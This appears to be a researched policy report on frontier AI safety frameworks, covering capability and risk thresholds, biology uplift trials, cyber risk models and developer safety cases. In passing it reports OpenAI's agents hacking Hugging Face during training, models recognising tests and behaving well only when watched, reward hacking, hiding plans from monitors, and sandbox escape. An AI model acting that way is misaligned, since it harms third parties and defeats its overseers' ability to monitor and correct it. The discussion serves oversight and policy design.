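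Anthropic's number is closer to what the company fears, but applying it takes a good deal of judgment. xAI's number took almost no judgment to apply, but it gave people little information about the risk. This trade-off helps explain why most developers describe their thresholds in words. A precise cutoff would be more persuasive if someone had shown that models above it were more dangerous.

### Crossing the line, then deciding whether to release

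A capability threshold can't determine by itself whether a model is safe to release, because safeguards change the risk without necessarily changing what the underlying model can do. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes two thresholds that work in sequence. An *enabling capability threshold* identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, an *acceptable deployment threshold* determines whether the developer may release the model with its safeguards in place. (A similar threshold can apply to further training.)

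Suppose a company finds that its model can help a novice make a known toxin, so the model has crossed the enabling threshold. The company then adds a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If a user sends 500 versions of the same request, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, about five will get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful those five answers are, how soon the company would notice and ban the user, and how well society could respond to an attack. The Forum includes all of these factors in the release decision.

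Developers describe the capabilities that could enable harm in much more detail than they describe how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable level" of remaining risk. A company could apply its capability threshold strictly and still release almost any model by judging the remaining risk leniently.

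The baseline the company uses to judge the remaining risk also matters. It can be fixed, such as the world in 2023, or it can move with rivals' models, so that the company looks only at marginal risk. The Forum sees problems with both. A fixed baseline may handicap a careful company while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten releases each raise the risk by 3%, each looks minor, but together they raise it by about 34%.

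OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. The Forum notes that OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind also considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

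### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

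Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Developers can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it, though they could reasonably object to a comparison with aviation, which has had decades to learn its methods.

The scores are a weak guide to how safe the companies are, because they reflect what each company wrote down, which may differ from what it does. They also measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved some subjective judgment. The criteria covered much more than thresholds. For instance, a company lost marks if it had no senior risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was zero. The results were published before the 2026 versions of the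 frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Most companies in the comparison scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. This is a serious weakness in an if-then policy, which covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders couldn't predict what a company would do at a threshold or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

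Stelling and colleagues would make both parts of the if-then rule measurable: the capability that triggers it and the safeguard it requires. A company might decide, for example, that once a model scores 60% on a virology test, its filters must block 99.9% of dangerous requests. The company would then have to show, by modelling how the harm could happen, that these two thresholds together keep the risk below a level it had stated in advance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that level. Without it, nobody can tell whether blocking 99.9% of dangerous requests is enough, or whether 99% would be.

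## The case for stating the tolerable risk in numbers

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company should set a numerical limit on the risk it will accept before it has a model to release, and then use that limit to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Without such a limit, nobody could tell whether a capability threshold was too high or too low.

### Why capability thresholds need a risk threshold

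Developers choose capability thresholds mostly by considering whether a capability could lead to severe harm. Koessler and colleagues object that this neglects how likely the harm is. Such a threshold can be too strict if hardly anyone wants to use the capability, and too lax if many people are ready to use it as soon as they have it.

Some thresholds mention probability without giving a figure. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's cyber threshold, which a model reaches if a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. They give the company partial credit and note that the phrase could be more precise. If one reader takes it to mean 5% and another 50%, they can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

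Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. Suppose its biology threshold corresponds to one expected death a year and its cyber threshold to 100. The company could probably save lives by moving some of its safety budget from biology to cyber, but it wouldn't notice this if it defined both thresholds only in terms of capabilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would reveal this even if the company set no limit on risk.

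Committing to a numerical limit in advance leaves a company less room to declare any estimate acceptable once its product is finished. A risk threshold also lets the developer choose how to reduce the risk, so a regulator doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may be obsolete in a year. But the regulator must still check each company's estimates, which takes a lot of effort and expertise.

### Aviation, nuclear power and rocket launches

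Other dangerous industries already use such numbers. US aviation limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion (10^-9) per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 (10^-4) per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million (10^-6) per year.

The units matter as much as the numbers. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at exactly the aviation limit has a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year. In a fleet of 10,000 such airliners, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% a year. A limit for AI would also have to specify a period and whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each stay just within a limit of one expected death a year, the expected total for the industry is almost ten deaths a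 year.

The choice of scenarios matters for the same reason. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 × 10^-6 for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 10^-4, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI company divided biological risk into ten scenarios and applied its old overall limit to each, it would be tolerating ten times as much risk in total.

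Between the two nuclear limits, Britain requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 favored this arrangement for AI. On the scale from -2 to +2, their average rating was 1.25 for setting a threshold for unacceptable risk, 0.91 for setting one for broadly acceptable risk, and 0.90 for requiring further safeguards in between unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. They were less sure that other industries' numbers would apply to AI.

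### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps. The company or regulator first chooses the tolerable risk. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Finally, it finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerable level.

For misuse, the simplest risk model multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability that each one succeeds. The AI model's effect is its uplift, the factor by which it multiplies the success rate. If nothing else changes,

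added successes a year = attempts a year × success rate without AI × (uplift − 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people attempt some kind of biological attack 20 times a year, and that 0.5% of attempts succeed without AI. That is 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. A regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 0.01 successes a year, or one extra a century. The model can then raise the success rate by at most a tenth, so the risk threshold translates into a capability threshold of 1.1x uplift.

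Now suppose a company's model has an uplift of 1.4. The success rate rises to 0.7%, and the model adds 0.04 successes a year, four times the limit. To release the model, the company needs safeguards that prevent at least three quarters of the added successes. The limit gives the company a target for its filters, though it still has to work out whether they can meet it.

The capability threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 2 attempts a year, a model could double the success rate and stay within the limit, but with 200 it could raise the rate by only 1%. A model might also encourage more people to try. If it increased attempts from 20 to 25 a year, the same 1.4-fold uplift would add 0.075 successes a year, almost twice as many as without the extra attempts. The company can't learn from testing the model how many people want to carry out an attack.

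### A trial with 153 novices

To use this method, someone has to measure the uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety classifiers removed, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

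The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but they got far fewer successes than they needed. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

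Other results were more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI might have made people somewhat worse. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the researchers chose it afterwards.

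Here is what the estimate would mean in the invented case, where the limit is 0.01 added successes a year:

| Uplift | Added successes a year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | -0.026 | Below the limit |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | At the limit |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.042 | About 4 times the limit |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 0.162 | About 16 times the limit |

The evidence is inconclusive about whether the model is over the threshold. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, there is about a 77% chance that the uplift exceeds 1.1. That is enough to show that the model is over the threshold if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if it is "beyond a reasonable doubt". A developer who had to show that the model was under the threshold would fail by either standard.

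A larger trial would help, but this limit is so strict that the trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (by a standard sample-size formula, for a 1.1-fold uplift in completing the core tasks). It would be more practical for a regulator to decide beforehand whether to apply the limit to the central estimate or, for a margin of safety, to the top of the interval. If the limit applied to the top of the interval, the company's safeguards would have to prevent about 94% of the added successes, compared with about three quarters if it applied to the central estimate.

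The trial also measured something different from the uplift in the formula. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. It tested separate laboratory tasks rather than whole attacks, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If an attack needed three such tasks in a row and a model gave a 1.42-fold uplift on each, the combined uplift would be nearly threefold. But if the model gave no help with another step that almost everyone fails, the attack might remain nearly as unlikely as without it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

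### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Researchers have gone further with cyberattacks, where there is more data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a capable state. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success and the damage per success into an expected loss in dollars a year.

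The hardest part is converting an AI model's test scores into these quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this by asking experts. They suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed in developing a certain kind of malware. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer again.

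Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers.

In the models, the best AI of 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two. The decreases may be partly artificial, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The researchers ask readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers.

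On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. The human experts also varied more among themselves on those quantities. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked that baseline. If a risk threshold fell between the two groups' estimates, the choice of estimators would determine whether the model passed.

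The amount of harm cybercrime already does is similarly uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a regulator allowed AI to add $1 billion a year, that would be an increase of 0.2% on the $500 billion estimate, but it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1% across the interval. The $1 billion figure also appears in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk, without a numerical probability.

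Anterola and colleagues want to use expected harm to set common minimum thresholds for all companies. Their method includes a multiplier for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for openly published weights because users can remove the safeguards. This would let a regulator treat two equally capable models differently, which a threshold based only on capability can't do. But the values they use for cyber, including this multiplier, are their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number.

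### Unreliable estimates

The main objection to risk thresholds is the lack of evidence for estimating risk. Frontier AI has no long record like aviation's, and the worst outcomes are rare events that may never have happened before. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that researchers studying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rely on uplift studies partly because they lack reliable estimates of the risk itself.

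The precedents from other industries may also be misleading. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list and bound the ways a system might fail. That isn't possible for a general-purpose AI system that people can use for almost anything. The EU's code of practice for such models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that means.

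Supporters have two replies. The first is that estimates can be useful before they are accurate. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "too dangerous" may have little to say to each other, but if one assumes 20 attempts a year and the other assumes 200, they know what to investigate. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their numbers despite the uncertainty. Nuclear engineers also had to start somewhere. Jackson and colleagues trace the modern approach to a study of reactor safety from 1975, which broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. (The comparison only goes so far, since engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and nobody can do that with a terrorist group.)

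The second reply is to rely on the number less. Koessler and colleagues would have a company compare its estimate with the risk threshold, but also consider its capability thresholds, expert judgment and basic principles of safe design. Exceeding the risk threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, instead of automatically blocking the release. The experts in the 2024 survey similarly agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22) and that a company that exceeds one should examine the model further before releasing it (1.49). Their average response on whether exceeding one should automatically forbid release was 0.00.

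This second reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the original argument. The number was supposed to stop companies from talking themselves into accepting a risk, and a company can still do that if it may weigh the number against other considerations. A risk threshold that only informs decisions is therefore most useful when the company has to publish its estimate and explain why it went ahead.

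### Convenient estimates

If a company can't change the limit, it has an incentive to change the estimate instead. In the invented case, a model with an uplift of 1.4 added 0.04 successes a year, well over the limit of 0.01. If the company assumed 4 attempts a year instead of 20, the estimate for the same model would fall to 0.008 and the model would pass. An outsider would find it hard to prove that 4 was wrong.

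The experts in the survey were more worried that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (an average rating of 1.44) than about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). Capability tests have the same weakness in principle, since a company can test its model half-heartedly, but another tester can at least repeat the test.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve a variety of outside assessors. A company could also have each assessor estimate how much the model helps with only one step of an attack, such as planning it or obtaining materials, which would make it hard for any assessor to aim for a particular total risk estimate.

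Governments could also supply some of the inputs. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while intelligence agencies know more about how many groups want to carry out attacks and how capable those groups are. If the government provided the number of attempted attacks, a company couldn't quietly change it from 20 to 4. The government's figure might still be wrong, but it would be the same for every company.

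### Choosing the number

Even with perfect risk estimates, someone would have to choose the limit, and that choice involves moral judgments about how much a life is worth in money, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Regulators have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The level that regulators called acceptable varied by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion a year for certain fixed installations in Switzerland.

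Regulators usually choose a limit by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. The surveyed experts mildly favored copying another industry, cost-benefit analysis and asking experts, and were neutral about using everyday risks. Cost-benefit analysis is the most principled of these methods but the hardest to carry out for AI. Maritime regulators measured benefit by company revenue when they worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. If an AI model helped scientists find a cure for a disease, most of the benefit might never appear in the developer's revenue, so this method would set the limit too strictly.

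Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make a moral choice about how much risk to accept, without stating it, whenever they release a model. A company that decides its remaining risk is "acceptable" has put some value on the lives at stake. Critics can fairly say that a precise number makes this moral choice look technical, but without a published number, people who would have chosen differently have no figure to object to.

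Who sets the threshold also matters. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", because the risks fall on everyone. It points out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. The surveyed experts strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (-1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (-0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

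Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds came mainly from outside the private sector. Private-sector respondents were about neutral on the idea on average (-0.08), while the others moderately favored it (0.70). Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the private-sector average reflects a small group.

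## The case for making developers show that a model is safe

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues didn't settle whether AI models had helped novices in the laboratory, so it showed neither that the models were dangerous nor that they were safe. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, a company may release one of these models anyway. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues instead that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that they are keeping risks below limits chosen by a regulator.

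### Why the developer?

One reason is that the developer creates the risk and can reduce it by running more tests, adding safeguards or giving fewer people access. People who might die in an epidemic started with the model's help didn't decide to train it and can't make it safer.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. It can run the model without filters, inspect the training data, and read logs of what the model did inside the company. An outsider with an ordinary account can do almost none of this. If outsiders had to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer would benefit from running fewer tests, since critics can't cite a test that nobody ran. Making the developer prove safety means that a missing test counts against the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer has the expertise to choose methods that suit its own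 system.

Finally, the developer gains from release. It collects the revenue, while most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people, and a company can't lose more than it owns. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore release some models that society would prefer to hold back. (This is also a reason to doubt the developer's judgment of its own evidence.)

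Delay also hurts people other than the developer, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to discover. Supporters of the argument can accept this and still hold that, when the evidence is unclear, the developer should wait, because it made the model and could have produced better evidence.

### Drugs and reactors

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration must refuse the drug if the results don't show that it is safe. An inconclusive trial therefore keeps the drug off the market.

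Under a 1938 US law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had to keep finding the application incomplete to stop it from taking effect. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so companies now have to wait for the FDA's approval. It also required them to show that their drugs work.

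Nuclear regulators ask for evidence about accidents that may never have happened. According to *Affirmative safety*, US regulators require evidence that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. At exactly that limit, a group of 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century. That is too rare to confirm by observation, so engineers calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

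Both analogies are weaker for AI. A drug has a stated use and dose, and trial patients resemble those who will take it later. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and people who want to misuse it will search for whatever the testers missed. A model also has no equivalent of a valve with a known failure rate. These differences make evidence of safety harder to produce. Evidence before release is also more important for AI, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet, whereas an agency can withdraw a bad drug.

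The precedents also show that caution can do harm. If the agency approves a bad drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but hardly anyone can identify the people who might have lived if it had not delayed a good one. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, and officials who approved AI models would have the same reason. Delaying a safe reactor can also do harm that is hard to see, because a coal plant may keep running in its place.

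### How the burden can change the decision

Suppose 2% of new models have some dangerous capability, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model does 200 times as much harm (*H*) as delaying a harmless one (*C*). By the formula *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), holding a model back is right when the probability that it is dangerous (*p*) is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

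If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 16 of them misses 4. If the test also clears 882 of the 980 harmless models, a model that passes has a 4 in 886 chance of being dangerous, or 0.45%, which is just low enough to release it. If the test catches only 60% of the dangerous models, it misses 8 and the chance rises to 0.9%. The company should then hold the model back, even though it passed.

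| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 886 | 890 |
| Dangerous models among them | 4 (0.45%) | 8 (0.9%) |
| Harm from releasing them all | 800 | 1,600 |
| Cost of holding them all back | 882 | 882 |

(The last two rows count the cost of delaying one harmless model as 1.)

The decision changes when the sensitivity is about 78%. Nobody knows a frontier-model test's sensitivity that precisely, because there are too few known dangerous models to try it on. Suppose the experts can say only that it is either 60% or 80%. Then the regulator can't prove that the models are too dangerous, and the company can't prove that they are safe enough. The company releases the models if the burden of proof is on the regulator, but has to keep them in the laboratory if the burden is on the company.

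Releasing the models by mistake is worse than holding them back by mistake. Holding them back when the test was good loses 882 − 800 = 82 units, while releasing them when the test was poor loses 1,600 − 882 = 718 units. So if there is more than about a 10% chance that the test is the poor one, holding back is better on average, and it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company.

This result depends on how bad the harm would be compared with the delay. If the harm were only 50 times as bad, the cutoff would be about 2%, and a model that passed either version of the test would be safe enough to release. The case for putting the burden on developers is strongest when the possible harm is enormous and the delay is short.

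### What testing alone can show

A company might respond by testing more. Suppose it tries *n* times to get dangerous help from a model and fails every time. If the model's true failure rate is *f*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

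*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the company can say that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Even at one in 10,000, a million dangerous requests a year would lead to 100 failures a year.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. A company learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of one question than from 30,000 different attempts, and the trials may not include the trick that a user discovers next month. If the company trains the model further, it can't simply assume that the old results still hold. *Affirmative safety* also cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognize when they are being tested, so a clean record might show only that the model behaves well during tests.

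A clean record is even weaker evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, but by the same calculation, 24 safe flights show only that the failure rate is below about 12%. Some of those flights had returned with damaged seals. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that surviving this damage before did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem.

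As an example, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least 10^-7 of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. To show by observation alone that its model was below this limit, a company would have to watch the model for 30 million years, so it needs an argument that connects the limit to things it can measure.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe for a stated use. Companies and regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport turned to safety cases after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer convincingly argues otherwise, so the method itself puts the burden of proof on the developer.

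In the invented example of biological attacks, a model with an uplift of 1.4 added 0.04 successful attacks a year, and the limit was 0.01. A very short safety case for that model might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year. |
| Argument | Without safeguards, it would add 0.04. The safeguards prevent at least three quarters of these, which leaves at most 0.01. |
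| Evidence | An uplift trial, a government estimate of the number of attempts, and the results of experts' efforts to get past the filter. |
| Scope | People use the model only through the company's own service, with the filter on. The case expires if the company trains the model further. |

The layout helps a reviewer see which parts to question. The claim follows from the argument by arithmetic, so the weak points are the figures of 0.04 and three quarters. A reviewer could point out that the trial was too small to rule out a much higher uplift, or that real attackers may be more persistent than the experts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, which implies that someone can challenge them.

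In this example, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues also sketch a simpler kind of case, an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. The developer consults experts to define a set of dangerous capabilities and presents test results to show that the model has none of them. The sketch includes a margin to allow for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

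An inability argument resembles a capability threshold in a company's safety framework. A company can follow its framework by showing that its model is below the threshold, but in a safety case it also has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough.

If a model has dangerous capabilities and nobody can fully rely on the safeguards, the developer might argue that the model won't use those capabilities to cause harm. That claim is much harder to support with tests of behavior. *Affirmative safety* suggests training two models that behave identically, one that follows instructions and one that would disobey if it thought nobody was watching. The developer would then have to tell them apart by looking only at their internals. According to the paper, no findings known in 2024 from research on models' internal workings would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

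### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring the evidence earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

Drug companies make their main case for a drug before they sell it, but an AI agent can do damage while still in training or testing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case made just before release would come too late to prevent such an attack.

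The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. They say developers should find and fix tasks that reward a model for cheating. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its plans from the people who monitor it. They should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and use a monitoring system that can pause a run by itself. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need to show separately that the finished model is safe to use or sell.

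In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the company's operational guidelines, which include approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as well as a place for dissent. He praises the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Buhl and colleagues support this doubt when they say that a safety case has to be more than a checklist of good practices. For example, the guidelines require developers to test the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the model works, but in a safety case developers would have to state how likely the model is to get out and explain why that likelihood is acceptable.

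OpenAI presents safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage of development or deployment. It also says that the new requirements slow its releases.

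### A ban by another name?

Critics object that if nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, requiring developers to do so amounts to banning frontier models. This is at least partly right for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues themselves say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has determined that Astra may have a critical level of cyber capability, so it can hardly argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out harmful cyberattacks.

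A long delay also changes the calculation. Suppose the loss from delay in the earlier example was for a three-month wait. If the company needs five years to produce the evidence, the loss is 20 times as large. The harm is then only 10 times the loss, and holding a model back is right only if the probability of danger is above 9%. By that standard, the company should release the model even if the test was poor.

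Supporters can reply that some harms are much larger. If the harm were 10,000 times as bad as a three-month delay, it would still be 500 times as bad as a five-year one. The cutoff would be 0.2%, and the company should keep holding the model back whichever test it had used. In that case, a ban that lasts until someone finds better evidence would be the right choice.

For most models, the requirement needn't be anything like a ban, because the standard of proof can rise with the stakes:

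| Harm compared with the cost of delay | The developer must show that the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

*Affirmative safety* similarly varies its limits. Its illustrative limits are one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and one in 100,000 for biological weapons. OpenAI takes a comparable approach to security, requiring the strictest protections for work involving Astra or cyber models. A regulator could use a compute or capability threshold to decide which developers need to make a case, then ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm grows.

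The other difficulty is that "proof" sounds like certainty, although the burden of proof in a court doesn't require it. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

This reply works only if someone says in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, officials can keep asking for more tests or accept almost anything, depending on how cautious they are. Sufficient evidence is also easier to define for a known danger than for one that nobody has thought of. For example, a company could show that its model doesn't help with ten kinds of attack, but the model might still help with an eleventh that the company hadn't considered.

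### Careful companies and their rivals

A company that accepts the burden of proof may lose business to one that doesn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its research. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped these measures could spend the money on a better model.

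The careful company's delay may also prevent less harm than it seems. In the example with the cutoff of 0.5%, suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. Holding back then prevents only half of the expected harm, so the cutoff rises to about 1%. A model that passed the poor test had a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, so the company should now release it. But its rivals can make the same calculation about the company, and then they all release their models.

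That is an argument for giving every developer the same burden at the same time. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for the industry. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September as a reason for such standards.

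The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. In a separate post, OpenAI called for international standards that would include shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Without such definitions, two companies could claim to have met the same burden of proof after doing very different amounts of work.

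A common rule would also suit large companies better than small ones. Anthropic says that a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long, and a start-up with twenty employees might spend months writing one. A regulator could exempt small companies, but then a small company with a dangerous model wouldn't have to show that the model is safe.

### Persuasive documents

A developer that has to argue that its model is safe may get better at arguing without making the model safer. It chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and its employees want the model to be released. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. They report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

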